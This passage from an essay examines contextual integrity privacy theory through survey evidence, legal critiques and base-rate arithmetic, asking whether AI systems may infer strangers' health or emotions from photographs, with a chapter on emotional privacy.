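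Participants judged images and video more negatively than speech and text. At work the difference was 2.7 points in the first sample and 4.3 in the second, and in healthcare it was 4.1 and 5.4. Roemmich and Andalibi's regressions and discussion support this finding, although they write in their introduction that people judged speech and text more negatively. The difference is small compared with the gap between work and healthcare. The survey treated images and video as one input, so it can't show whether people mind a single photograph less than continuous recording.

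The effects of purpose were similarly modest. Roemmich and Andalibi compared each purpose with the general one of giving the employer or provider insight into people's wellbeing. At work, detecting whether someone might harm others raised comfort by 6 to 7 points, while inferring an individual's mental health lowered it by about 3.5. In healthcare, only the early diagnosis of neurological disorders such as dementia raised comfort significantly, by 2.2 points in the first sample and 3.5 in the second. Developing a therapy chatbot lowered comfort by almost 8 points.

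### Does purpose need its own parameter?

Roemmich and Andalibi conclude that contextual integrity should add purpose to its five parameters. Within each context, people's comfort changed with the purpose, although the subject, the recipient and the terms of consent and storage were the same. An evaluator who recorded only the five parameters would give the same description to two scenarios that people judged differently.

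Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) also argue in *CA-CI* that CI includes purpose only implicitly, in the transmission principle, which makes it hard to notice when an organisation starts using the same information for something else. Their example is Foodinho, a food-delivery company whose customers rate their deliveries. A customer may reasonably expect the company to use the rating to evaluate its service. If the company also uses it to evaluate the courier, the rating, the customer and the company are the same, but the courier may lose work. One could reply, as Malkin did about voice recordings, that a company which judges couriers has taken on the role of an employer, so the recipient has changed. An evaluator can describe the case either way, but listing purpose separately makes the change harder to overlook.

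Datta had earlier proposed adding the recipient's use of the information, an idea that had increasingly persuaded Nissenbaum by 2019. Use usually matches purpose, but purpose is what someone intends or declares, and use is what they actually do. The man on the platform, for example, could ask out of concern and later repeat the answer as gossip. Vignettes avoid this complication because respondents take the stated purpose as true, but a chatbot's operator has to decide whether to believe the purpose a user states.

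The survey evidence alone does not show that purpose belongs among the parameters, because many things affect comfort. In Roemmich and Andalibi's results, participants who trusted their employer 15 points more on a 100-point scale were about 8 points more comfortable on average, a difference larger than the effect of any purpose at work. Nobody proposes trust as a parameter, since it describes the respondent and not the flow. Purpose is a reasonable candidate, whatever the size of its effect in one survey, because it describes the flow and people can state norms about it, such as "only to treat me".

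The effect of purpose also depends on which purposes researchers compare. Purpose had the strongest influence of any feature in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the uses ranged from counting customers to predicting their health. Roemmich and Andalibi mostly chose purposes that promised some benefit to workers or patients, and they acknowledge that this may have made the answers more positive. The differences might have been much larger if their survey had included purposes such as curiosity, gossip and blackmail.

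### Present states and predictions

In an online vignette survey of 598 people, Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi tested whether people judge AI outputs about someone's present state, such as "she is exhausted", differently from predictions, such as "she will probably develop depression". They introduced the term "data distance" for how far removed an AI output feels from the person it describes. Their vignettes varied this distance, the type of information and the recipient, which could be an advertiser, a government agency, a technology firm or a medical team. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise the survey in their symposium report.

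Participants considered it more appropriate for these recipients to receive information about the present or near future than about the distant future, particularly when it concerned identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of information about the present or near future. This may be surprising because conclusions about someone's present condition are often more reliable and more immediately useful to an employer or advertiser. Perhaps people object to predictions about the distant future because they can't yet confirm or correct them.

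The result is a comparison, so it does not show that participants approved of inferences about the present. Ingber and Andalibi also gave the outputs public-interest purposes, because people found it hard to tell what such outputs were for. Guessing whether an unnamed runner has heat illness to satisfy a stranger's curiosity has no such purpose. Pregnancy is hard to place on this scale because it is a present condition that matters largely for what it implies about the coming months.

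### From institutions to strangers

The recipients in all three surveys were organisations, such as shops, employers, hospitals and government agencies. A private person with a chatbot usually has less power over the people in his pictures than an employer has over staff. He may also have less reason to know about their health, and no professional duty to keep that information confidential. Since the recipient mattered so much in these studies, we can't assume that a comfort score of 32 or 50 would apply to the man on the platform. Ahmed and colleagues found that bystanders would share more with visually impaired people, which also suggests that the asker's identity and needs matter.

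We can generalize with some confidence that people who accept a camera do not necessarily accept every conclusion that software can draw from its pictures. Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants would have let a shop film them, but most would have refused when the purpose was to judge their work. This counts against the argument that people who sit in public view cannot object to what others infer about them.

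A survey on strangers' photographs could vary who asks the question, why they ask, and whether they want a description of the picture or an inference about the person's health or emotions. It should also vary the source of the picture, because people may judge a snapshot taken on a station platform differently from a portrait that its subject posted online. Respondents should imagine themselves both as the person uploading the picture and as the person in it, because people who would like to ask a chatbot about a crying stranger may feel differently about a stranger asking the same about them.

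### Averages, norms and minorities

A norm concerns what other people may properly do, so a comfort score, which measures how a person would feel, does not by itself establish one. A patient may dread her doctor's questions about drinking and still think the doctor ought to ask them. Roemmich and Andalibi considered asking what was appropriate, but they asked about comfort because companies can influence people's judgements and workers and patients often have little real choice about consenting. Ingber and Andalibi asked about appropriateness, which is closer to the norms that contextual integrity relies on.

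A norm also requires some agreement, which an average doesn't measure. The standard deviation of the comfort ratings, a measure of their spread, was about 32 points in both contexts. If half the respondents had answered 18 and the other half 82, the average would be 50 and the standard deviation 32, even though nobody had given a neutral answer. Roemmich and Andalibi's respondents were not necessarily split like this, but around 70% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between people rather than between scenarios. The average of 50 for healthcare therefore doesn't establish that Americans share a norm of mild tolerance. The low average for work is somewhat better evidence of a shared objection, and Zhang and colleagues' finding that about four in five would refuse productivity evaluations is stronger still.

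Averages can also hide the concerns of minorities. Roemmich and Andalibi follow the privacy researchers McDonald and Forte, who argue that norms can exclude vulnerable people and that researchers should therefore study privacy from those people's point of view. The first sample contained only six trans or non-binary people, too few to support a conclusion about them. The second contained 44, and in healthcare they were about 15 points less comfortable than men after adjustment for the other factors, a difference nearly as large as the gap between healthcare and work.

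The results for marginalised participants are more mixed than the manuscript's opening summary, which describes them as consistently more concerned than the general population. Average comfort in the second sample was the same as in the first or slightly higher. Within the second sample, Asian participants were about 8 points less comfortable than white participants with emotion inference at work, while Black participants were about 7 points more comfortable. Such differences can cancel out in an average. People with mental illness showed no consistent pattern across the two samples, although written responses in Roemmich and Andalibi's study suggest that some might welcome the technology because they hope it would make doctors take their complaints seriously.

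A survey is therefore relevant at more than one step of the CI heuristic. The majority's answers help identify the entrenched norm at step 5. The answers of a group that expects to suffer from a practice belong with the harms in step 7, and they can count against a flow that most people accept. Roemmich, Martin and Schaub want firmer protection than this weighing offers. In their version of the theory, a flow must fit its context and also leave everyone's dignity secure, judged by minimum conditions such as bodily health and freedom from a life of fear. A flow that left anyone below that minimum would fail this test even if most people were comfortable with it.

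### Resignation and approval

To "expect" something can mean to predict it or to think it proper. A commuter may expect a train to be late without thinking that it should be. Contextual integrity depends on what people think is proper, but they may tell a researcher only what they have learned to predict. Zhang and colleagues measured both. Surprise correlated only 0.44 with discomfort and 0.35 with refusal, so many participants must have disliked practices that did not surprise them, or accepted ones that did.

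Ingber and Andalibi measured digital resignation, roughly the feeling that one can't do anything about what companies learn. People with more digital resignation judged the information flows less appropriate. They had apparently given up on preventing the practices without coming to approve of them. A researcher who looked only at behaviour, such as whether people keep using a service, could easily mistake these people for supporters.

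In other settings, resignation and approval are harder to tell apart. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe interviews in which 19 American high school students were mostly comfortable with their schools' educational software, but the students had to use it, so their comfort may have been compliance. In another study, of seven college athletes, trust in coaches and institutions may have led the athletes to justify after the fact data sharing that they would otherwise have considered a violation.

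People's answers can also change during a study. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants said of facial recognition, "I've become desensitized to the practice". Yet participants overall became more likely to refuse the practices over the ten days, and 60% said the study had made them more aware of how organisations could use the technology. One said that he had answered the first questions without much thought and had become "consistently no for certain ones" by the last few days. His later answers are probably better evidence of what he thinks is appropriate, but most people have not thought about the question for that long.

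## What if there is no settled norm, or the norm shifts?

An evaluator can use surveys to learn what people think of cameras in shops or of software that reads employees' faces. But there may be no norm yet for a man asking a chatbot about a woman on a railway platform. This is partly why the curious stranger in the marathon case got no clear verdict. An evaluator can borrow a norm from an older practice or weigh interests and values directly. Both methods leave a lot to the evaluator's judgement, and critics of contextual integrity argue that companies would exploit this. Settled norms may also change, sometimes because a company wants them to.

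### Four analogies for one answer

People often judge a new practice by comparing it with an old one. At least four older practices resemble the platform case. The table applies each to the answer "She may be pregnant", given to the man who took the photograph.

| Analogy | Familiar norm | Verdict on the answer | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by's glance | Anyone may look at a stranger and think what they like, but should not stare or pry | Acceptable, since he could have guessed it himself | She could have seen him looking, and he would have had only his own experience to go on |
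| A doctor's examination | A doctor examines a patient with her agreement and reports to her | Unacceptable, unless the woman herself asks | Nobody is treating her, and the chatbot's operator has no doctor's duties towards her |
| A detective's deduction | An investigator with a proper reason may conclude whatever the evidence supports | Acceptable in a search for a missing person, unacceptable for curiosity | Nobody is investigating her |
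| A press caption | An editor states what the picture shows and what a reporter has confirmed | Unacceptable, although "She is crying" would be fine | A caption reaches the public and the newspaper answers for it, while the chatbot replies to one person |

These norms are plausible interpretations of what people ordinarily do, and survey results might show that they need correcting. The man would prefer the first analogy and the woman the second, and each could point to a real similarity.

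CI gives some help in choosing a comparison. The chatbot resembles a detective mainly in its reasoning, since both infer hidden facts from small visible details. Nissenbaum evaluates a flow independently of the reasoning behind it, so this likeness should count for little, and the roles of the parties, the type of information and the transmission principle should count for more. But the doctor's examination is the closest match on information type and the passer-by's glance is the closest on recipient, and CI has no rule for which parameter matters more.

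Nissenbaum no longer requires a precedent, and she assesses targeted advertising without relying on an older counterpart to the profiles that companies derive from people's online behaviour. These profiles serve advertising networks and arguably harm the people profiled. Researchers have found that the practice discriminates by gender and race. There is also growing evidence that it makes consumers trust online commerce less, which undermines the purposes of the marketplace.

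But the last point depends on knowing that the context is commerce. An evaluator who gives up looking for a precedent for the platform photograph still has to decide which context's purposes to consider.

### One photograph, several contexts

Suppose a street photographer posts a picture on a photography site of a man sitting on a kerb with his head in his hands. A neighbour reposts it in a local group to ask whether anyone knows him. A campaigner uses it in an appeal about homelessness. A recruiter considering the man's job application recognises him in it. Any of them might ask a VLM whether he is ill or drunk.

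People often speculate about the subject's feelings when they look at art photography, and few would object if the photographer's followers used a chatbot to do it. The neighbour may have good reason to ask whether the man needs a doctor, but not to announce a diagnosis to the whole group. The campaigner can make her point about homelessness without guessing about this man's drinking. The recruiter's question breaks the same norm as the employer's in the marathon case. The picture is the same each time, and the file may contain nothing that shows the context of the question.

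In *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022), the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill extended CI from privacy to all human concerns and suggested that evaluators of social media should consider the norms of several contexts. Van de Poel agreed in a response, *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022), but thought this missed the main problem. Social media blur the boundaries between friendship, work and public debate, so people no longer know which norms to apply. They may need new norms, quite unlike the existing ones. They also have to decide whether they want technology to blur these boundaries at all, and existing norms cannot settle that.

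Diamantis quotes two passages from Nissenbaum's 2010 book. In one, Nissenbaum rejects the idea that social networking sites form a new context with their own rules. In the other, she says she knows no way to handle conflicts between contexts "except case-by-case". She also allows that some conflicts may be intractable.

The case of the man on the kerb is easier if an evaluator assesses each question separately instead of looking for the one context to which the photograph belongs. The recruiter's question belongs to the context of work, wherever the picture appeared before. It is still difficult to assess a question from someone who asks in two roles at once. If the neighbour is also the man's landlord, he may be asking out of both concern and self-interest, and may not know which is stronger.

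Some researchers accept such uncertainty and try to measure it. In Multiverse Privacy Theory, as Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe it, Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo model a privacy decision as a set of alternative "universes", each with a different combination of circumstances. They surveyed 500 people about 96 scenarios involving large language models and found that judgements varied substantially between individuals and between contexts. A chatbot's operator might use such a model to estimate how many people would object to answering the landlord, but not to determine whether the objectors are right.

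### Would neutral judges come to favour companies?

Diamantis argues that this looseness makes CI dangerous as law. He thinks the theory would work in court like a Trojan horse, a computer program that seems useful but has a hidden and potentially malicious function. His method is legal realism, which means predicting what the people who apply a law will actually decide. He asks readers to imagine an impartial judge applying CI to a dispute between a company that collects data and a person who says the company violated her privacy.

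The judge's first difficulty is weighing values. Supporters of CI say an evaluator should consider autonomy, freedom, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth, among others, but they do not rank these values or say whether the purposes of a context outweigh them. People also disagree about what freedom and democracy mean. Diamantis concludes that there may be no clear-cut violations under CI. Even if someone searched a person's bedside diary without a warrant, the judge would have to consider whether security favoured the search.

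People can also dispute which context applies. Nissenbaum compared internet search to research in a public library, where librarians keep readers' records confidential. Diamantis expects that Google would instead describe its users as consumers of its services, or as a product it sells to advertisers. The advertisers and the websites in the search results would have their own descriptions, and all of them might be accurate. The library comparison could even hurt users. Diamantis had to hand over his driving licence to get his son a library card, so Google could use the comparison to argue that it may demand identification before every search.

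A lawsuit over the platform photograph could go the same way. The woman would say the chatbot's operator had passed medical information about her to a stranger, while the operator would say it offers a tool for describing pictures and might call blind users as witnesses. The judge could not use the five parameters to decide which description to start from.

According to Diamantis, companies would usually win such disputes even before an impartial judge. They can pay for better lawyers and for the few experts who understand complicated data flows. They can argue a consistent position in many courts, while the people who sue them have different aims and little money. They also design the products, so they influence what kind of setting an outsider sees. A judge who finds no settled norm may look for written evidence of what the parties expected, and often the only document is the company's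 privacy policy. The woman on the bench never agreed to the operator's policy, but she would have no document to offer in response.

Diamantis supports this prediction with general observations about litigation, not with cases decided under CI. Clear rules can favour companies too, and he himself says that the notice-and-choice approach in American law left them almost unconstrained. His argument also applies less to a developer using CI to decide how a chatbot should behave than to a court. This would probably not reassure him, since he thinks judges are better protected from industry pressure than legislators and regulators are.

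Diamantis suggests some repairs to CI. Its supporters could specify whose view of the context takes priority, for example the data subject's. In the lawsuit above, the judge would then start from the woman's description. Supporters could also rank the values, perhaps putting dignity first unless the stakes for security or efficiency are very high. Diamantis doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity, because one party's perception of the context would have replaced the context itself.

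### How a practice becomes the norm

Suppose a phone's photo app begins by labelling some faces "smiling". A year later it adds "tired", and then "unwell". Each new label differs only slightly from what users have already accepted, so nobody notices a breach. By the end, people expect their phones to comment on strangers' health, and an evaluator looking for the entrenched norm finds that expectation. In a 2010 passage that Diamantis quotes, Nissenbaum admitted that her framework "appears to provide no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". She hoped that the strength of social contexts would prevent a society from giving up its privacy little by little. Diamantis replies that a patient company could bring about such a shift deliberately, with each step acceptable under CI.

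He adds that judges' mistakes would push norms toward permitting more. If a judge wrongly forbids a practice, the company can change it slightly and try again. If a judge wrongly permits one, people get used to it, and it becomes part of the norm that later judges apply. To take an invented figure, if each judge had a one in ten chance of wrongly permitting a practice, and a company tried ten variations before ten different judges, the chance of at least one wrong permission would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A person who objects can't keep trying in the same way, because she cannot alter the practice to force a new hearing.

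Norms sometimes become stricter. Nissenbaum gives the example of metadata, such as records of which numbers a telephone has called. People had long thought it acceptable for law enforcement to use these records, but after Edward Snowden revealed the American government's surveillance practices in 2013, many demanded limits on them. A practice can also continue without people's approval, as the resigned participants in Ingber and Andalibi's survey showed. So an evaluator who asks people what is proper may still find the older norm after behaviour has changed, at least for a while.

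CI has a further defence in principle, because its moral evaluation applies to norms as well as new practices. An evaluator could find that labelling strangers as "unwell" has become normal but is still wrong. Under the current heuristic, however, she stops once a flow conforms to the relevant norms, so she would never reach this question. Van de Poel makes a similar point about injustice, which is that technology can reinforce an existing imbalance of power without violating any entrenched norm, and the norm itself may have survived because it suits powerful people. Suppose supervisors in an office building have always watched the cleaners closely and left the managers alone. Software that reports only tired-looking cleaners would fit this norm.

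O'Neill replied to van de Poel in 2023 that her general version of the approach has mechanisms for balancing caution with the need for change. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that passively waiting for clear breaches to surface is "untenable". Evaluating important norms from time to time, even when nobody has broken them, would be consistent with Nissenbaum's view, but it would give up much of the convenience of starting from norms.

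Companies can also influence the expectations more directly. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that at the 2026 symposium on CI, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe used the term "context gaming" for when an organisation strategically shapes users' expectations or exploits contextual cues so that a questionable flow seems acceptable. One method is the dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. For example, a chatbot's operator could put a stethoscope icon beside the upload button and name the feature "Wellness Check". Users would soon feel they were in a healthcare setting, where questions about symptoms are normal. The woman in the photograph would have no say in this, even though the expectations concern information about her.

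Apthorpe proposes combining CI with data minimisation, the principle in the European Union's data protection regulation that personal data should be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a purpose. An organisation can also game this principle, by defining its purpose so broadly that everything becomes necessary. But its weaknesses differ from those of CI, so one test may catch what the other misses. If the operator says that its purpose is to describe pictures for blind people, it doesn't need to guess whether anyone is pregnant, even if its users have come to expect such guesses. But if the stated purpose is to answer any question about any picture, data minimisation hardly restrains the operator, and an evaluator has to rely on the norms about who may learn of a pregnancy. Apthorpe applied both tests to Discord's age checks and to Meta's use of AI to personalise advertising,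 and showed that they can give different results.

### Prégent's case against using the theory for disruptive technology

The objections so far concern norms that are disputed or that someone has manipulated. Prégent argues that for some technologies there are no norms to apply at all. Her subject is socially disruptive technology, which severely changes the norms and values of the setting it enters. Her examples include civil aviation, the World Wide Web and the contraceptive pill. The argument can be set out in five steps:

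1. The norms of a context have authority because the history, culture and purposes of that context shaped them.
2. A norm from one context therefore has no such authority in another.
3. A socially disruptive technology overturns the norms and values of the context it enters, in effect creating a new context, where new norms and values take time to settle.
4. Until they settle, an evaluator has no entrenched norms or values in the new context and cannot legitimately borrow them from elsewhere.
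5. CI evaluates practices by entrenched norms and contextual values, so it can assess such a technology only in retrospect.

Prégent illustrates the second step with Nissenbaum's comparison of web search to libraries. Nissenbaum chose libraries because they, like web search, are public repositories of knowledge. But so are newspapers, radio and the Yellow Pages, whose norm is open access. An evaluator who compared web search to them could approve of search companies that monitor their users. An evaluator who chooses libraries still has to choose between norms. The Library Bill of Rights, as Nissenbaum reads it, requires strict confidentiality, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA Patriot Act let the government obtain library records.

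A defender of CI can reply that the moral evaluation will correct a badly chosen comparison. Prégent answers that an evaluator reaches the moral evaluation only after finding that the practice departs from a norm. If she compares it with a lenient norm from another context, she may find no departure and stop. Nissenbaum's decision to drop the precedent helps only partly. An evaluator who admits that no norm covers the practice goes on to the moral evaluation, but one who wrongly thinks she has found a norm does not. It would be safer to carry out the moral evaluation whenever the norm comes from an analogy.

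Prégent also doubts that the moral evaluation gives reliable results. Nissenbaum lists curing illness and relieving suffering among the values of American healthcare. Someone who looked at how the system actually runs might list efficiency and bringing drugs to market quickly. It is unclear whether an evaluator should use the values a context has or the ones it ought to have. Prégent draws on the sociologist James Rule, who thinks such evaluations are more likely to amount to "friendly persuasion" than to reveal a single right answer.

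The third step of the argument is probably the weakest, because a technology can upset some norms in a context and leave others intact. People now disagree about what a stranger may find out from a photograph, but almost everyone still thinks that doctors should keep patients' secrets and that an employer should ask an employee about her health instead of spying on her. Someone applying CI can still use these norms to judge an employer's request. Prégent's argument applies better to the man on the platform, because the norm about looking at strangers is the one that VLMs unsettle. She acknowledges that she sets no threshold for how much a technology must disrupt norms before the theory no longer applies to it. Her doctoral thesis, *Emotional privacy* (2026), is about emotion recognition technology.

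Prégent's remedy is to forbid comparisons between different contexts, so that evaluators judge a new practice only by the norms of the context it enters. For the photograph, this would have the awkward result of ruling out the doctor, the detective and the press caption but keeping the passer-by's glance, the analogy most favourable to the man. A norm borrowed from another context may have less authority than a native one, as her second step implies, but it can still draw attention to what the nearest comparison leaves out, such as the harm of telling a third party about someone's pregnancy.

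### What is left for the theory to do

Nissenbaum partly agrees with the critics. She writes that finding the relevant entrenched norm may be impossible, because new kinds of information and new actors emerge at a dizzying pace and sometimes change the contexts themselves. She would therefore relax the heuristic's steps, but would still have evaluators map a flow by its five parameters and judge it, as well as they can, by interests, values and the purposes of the context. She calls this messy, uncertain and burdensome, but "an ideal worth striving for".

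Any careful moral thinker would consider people's interests and general values such as autonomy, so it is fair to ask whether CI still contributes anything distinctive. Its five parameters help us identify what has changed, but not which changes are wrong. If CI adds anything to the verdict, it must come from the purposes of the context.

Those purposes matter in the recruiter's case because medical confidentiality does less to encourage people to see a doctor if employers can learn the same things in other ways. Someone who weighed only the recruiter's interests against the applicant's could easily overlook this effect on other patients. But she could also include it in an ordinary assessment of consequences, so the theory's contribution is to make sure she looks for it.

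The platform case is harder, because it is doubtful that being among strangers in public is a context in Nissenbaum's sense. Travellers' purpose is to get somewhere, which has little to do with who may guess at a pregnancy. An evaluator could say that the purpose of public life is to let people move about freely without explaining how they look, but she has probably chosen that purpose because she already values that freedom. Her conclusion would then rest mostly on general ethics. Van de Poel has a similar doubt about the "shared ends" by which O'Neill's wider version judges technology. He thinks they may be too broad and vague to give any real normative guidance, and mentions human capabilities, roughly what people are able to do and be, as a possible alternative.

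Sophia Wushanley raised a related objection at the 2026 symposium. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's summary of her talk, she suggested accepting that privacy often restricts the flow of information and that other values may sometimes justify a loss of privacy. Her example was a doctor deciding whether to tell public health authorities about a patient's disease. Both Wushanley and Nissenbaum would let the doctor report it, but on Wushanley's view the patient may lose some privacy for a good reason, while on Nissenbaum's an appropriate report takes no privacy away. Wushanley's description makes the patient's loss explicit, whereas Nissenbaum's avoids suggesting that privacy is an obstacle to public health.

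Where there is no entrenched norm, CI also loses its usual way of settling close cases, which is to favour the established practice. Nissenbaum suggests a rule that could replace it, under which those who process data should have to show that the results cause no harm and meet the expectations of individuals and society. The chatbot's operator would then have to justify telling the man that the woman may be pregnant, and his curiosity would be a poor justification. This rule gives an answer where weighing the values did not. But it concerns who should bear the risk of a mistake, and a supporter of a quite different theory of privacy could adopt it.

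### Would consent or secrecy do better?

Nissenbaum writes that when evaluators cannot find an entrenched norm, CI "fares no worse" than other accounts of privacy in which social norms play a role. This claim is modest because it does not obviously cover theories that try to do without such norms. The main candidates are theories based on consent and those based on secrecy.

Under a simple consent theory, the picture, the upload and the answer each violated the woman's privacy, because she did not agree to any of them. Diamantis values this clarity, because a judge can recognise at least some violations without weighing democracy against efficiency, and a fixed standard changes less as people get used to new practices. But under the same rule, a bystander who tells a paramedic about an unconscious woman's symptoms would also violate her privacy, and so would a newspaper that prints a crowd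 scene violate the privacy of the people in it. A defender would have to add exceptions for emergencies and journalism, which would make the theory depend on context. If the defender instead argued that people who sit in public have implicitly agreed to whatever follows, the theory would permit everything it had forbidden. What counts as implicit agreement also depends on convention, so it can shift too.

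People who do consent often cannot tell what their data will reveal. Nissenbaum argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies cannot fix this flaw in the notice-and-consent model. It is easier to establish that the man accepted the chatbot's terms, but that shows only his consent to the use of information about her.

A theory based on secrecy gives a definite answer only after someone has decided whether an inferable fact is already public, which is the point in dispute. The woman did not keep her appearance secret, so if that is the relevant fact, the chatbot may state what it infers from it. But she told nobody on the platform about the pregnancy, so if that is the relevant fact, the chatbot has exposed a secret. The theory works better for facts that leave no trace in the picture, such as the contents of her diary.

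So the rivals do no better on the platform case, though they give more definite answers in some others. Diamantis admits that every alternative may be worse and that CI might erode privacy more slowly than they do. Finally, he suggests adding a few prohibitions that hold in every context, whatever people have come to accept, with facial recognition in public spaces as a possible example. A ban on telling strangers that someone in a photograph may be pregnant would be as clear as any consent rule, and it would not weaken as people got used to phones offering such inferences. But it would also stop a chatbot from mentioning a possible pregnancy to a bystander trying to help a woman who had collapsed, unless the ban included an exception for emergencies.

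## What changes when machines infer the states of everyone?

The man on the platform asks about one woman. Suppose instead that the railway company uses software to answer the same question about every passenger on its cameras, all day and at every station. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy*, Transport for London ran a similar trial of emotional surveillance at some Underground stations, with the stated aims of preventing crime, measuring satisfaction and attracting more advertisers.

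An evaluator using contextual integrity would describe the station's software by its information flows, each of which may look harmless. A guard who glances at a passenger and thinks she seems upset does nothing wrong, and the company may learn no more from a single output of the software than it would from the guard's glance. Someone could accept each output individually and still object to software that infers the state of everyone in the station.

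*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) uses CI to analyse a related problem, compositional privacy harm. This harm has three conditions: every step is lawful in itself, every step is necessary for the outcome, and the whole chain carries information out of its original context, against that context's norms, with a real effect on the person. In the paper's example, national law allows a cancer survivor to withhold the past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return. Later the chatbot, with its memory feature on, helps fill in an insurance questionnaire. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the applicant as a higher risk. Someone who reviewed the chatbot or the insurer separately would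 find nothing wrong. Such cases also count against Mainz's Inference Principle, which assumes that innocent steps can't add up to a wrong.

The station does not quite fit this definition, because removing one passenger's reading would change almost nothing for the others. It also differs from what KC and colleagues call cumulative risk, where each step is already a little faulty and a careful reviewer could notice the fault. Each reading in the station looks acceptable and no single one is necessary for the harm, but the harm may still grow with the number of readings.

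### A million photographs

The effect of checking many people is easiest to see in the errors. In this invented example, software checks 1,000,000 photographs, each of a different person, for signs of a condition such as depression. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, is 90%. The table compares the results for a crowd in which 5% of people have the condition with those for a clinic in which 50% do.

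| | Crowd (5% have the condition) | Clinic (50% have the condition) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Correct alarms | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| People without the condition | 950,000 | 500,000 |
| False alarms | 95,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 30% | about 89% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 89.5% | 85% |

The software is the same in both columns. An alarm multiplies the odds that someone has the condition by a fixed amount:

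sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8

When the software flags someone as depressed, the odds that the person is depressed rise eightfold. In the clinic, they rise from 1:1 to 8:1. In the crowd, they rise from 1:19 to only 8:19, so a flagged passenger is still more likely not to be depressed.

The last row of the table shows how a single accuracy score can mislead. The software is right more often in the crowd than in the clinic because most passengers don't have the condition, and it mostly raises no alarm for them. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 95% of the crowd but would miss everyone with the condition. A company could advertise almost 90% accuracy for a system whose alarms are usually wrong. To make alarms in the crowd as trustworthy as those in the clinic, its developers would have to reduce false alarms from 95,000 to 5,000, which requires a specificity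 of about 99.5%.

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) criticises accuracy scores for other reasons. Nobody seems able to say how high a score must be for a system to count as working, and developers choose the cut-off that turns a probability into a label. If a model gives someone an 80% probability of belonging to a category, a cut-off of 79% puts her in it but a cut-off of 81% does not. The railway company could raise the cut-off to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more people who are ill.

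So the same method can work in a clinic and fail in a station. People usually come to a clinic because they or their doctors already suspect something, which is why the condition is so common there. A clinician can also ask questions and order another test before anyone acts on the result. An evaluator would notice that the recipient and the transmission principle are different in the station. But she would record the same information type, "possible depression", in both places, even though a positive result is right about nine times in ten in the clinic and about three times in ten in the station.

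CI has no parameter for accuracy. At whichever step an evaluator considers accuracy, she needs to know the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people the system examines. She can't learn this from the photograph or the norm. She could also describe the information type more exactly, as "an unconfirmed alarm that is right about three times in ten". Few people would think a railway company has any use for such information about its passengers.

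### A system that makes no mistakes

Perfect software would raise 50,000 correct alarms in the crowd and no false ones, so nobody could object to it on the grounds of error. Current models are far from this accurate when they judge what people feel, but Prégent thinks that the perfect case raises the deeper problem. In one of the propositions accompanying her thesis, she states that the ethical risks of emotion recognition technology (systems that identify emotions from faces, voices or other signals) come mainly from its potential future accuracy, not its current inaccuracies.

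In *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, Prégent (2026) imagines a system that combines signals from the face, voice, behaviour and body to infer people's feelings very accurately and in real time, adjusting for differences between individuals and cultures. She argues that such a system would damage social life because it worked well.

Prégent's argument starts from the fact that people partly choose how they express emotion. Smiles are sometimes involuntary, but a mother also smiles on purpose to encourage a toddler to take a few more steps. Chosen expressions often work without matching the feeling behind them. A man who has decided he was wrong may apologise while still irritated, and the other person takes his softened voice and lowered gaze as a commitment to do better. A doctor may hide her worry to calm a patient, and a teacher may hide frustration from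 a struggling pupil. Prégent doesn't regard this as deception. Such expressions depend on what she calls partial opacity: other people can read enough to respond, but they have to interpret what they see and may revise their interpretation. If a screen displayed "irritation" during the apology, the listener would judge the man by that label.

People also express feelings they are still trying to have. Someone may offer forgiveness before her resentment has gone, and the offer commits her to overcoming it. A device that revealed the remaining resentment would make her seem insincere, although she meant what she said.

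Prégent uses the term "affective determinism" for a society that treats detected feelings as the authority on whether people are sincere, trustworthy or good. In such a society, a hospital might judge a nurse by how anxious she felt rather than by how well she reassured her patients.

Greater accuracy can make these inferences more harmful because it leaves people less room to dispute them. If 70% of alarms are false, a passenger whom the software flags as depressed can deny it, and others have good reason to believe her. If the software is never wrong, her denial only shows that she is hiding something. But the harm also depends on how much people trust the system. They would dismiss her denial just as quickly if the software were wrong but they trusted it. An unreliable system with a good reputation could therefore both mislabel people and take away their chance to correct the label.

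Customs might adapt to such a technology, as they have to others, but Prégent argues that the new customs would not provide the same goods. If people accepted an apology only after a device had confirmed that the person apologizing felt guilty, nobody could take responsibility before feeling guilty. This argument is persuasive for apologies and forgiveness but less so for politeness, since people who could see that everyone is mildly irritated with everyone else might stop minding.

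### The right to emotional privacy

In her thesis, Prégent turns this argument into a moral right. Someone's right to emotional privacy is violated if and only if her expressive ability is defeated, meaning that she can no longer meaningfully manage what her expressions reveal. The thesis distinguishes actual from standing emotional privacy. A person loses actual emotional privacy whenever somebody reads a feeling that she would rather have hidden, as when she blushes. She loses standing emotional privacy when her efforts to hide or select what she shows stop making a difference. An ordinary blush does not violate the right, because she can still try to hide the next one.

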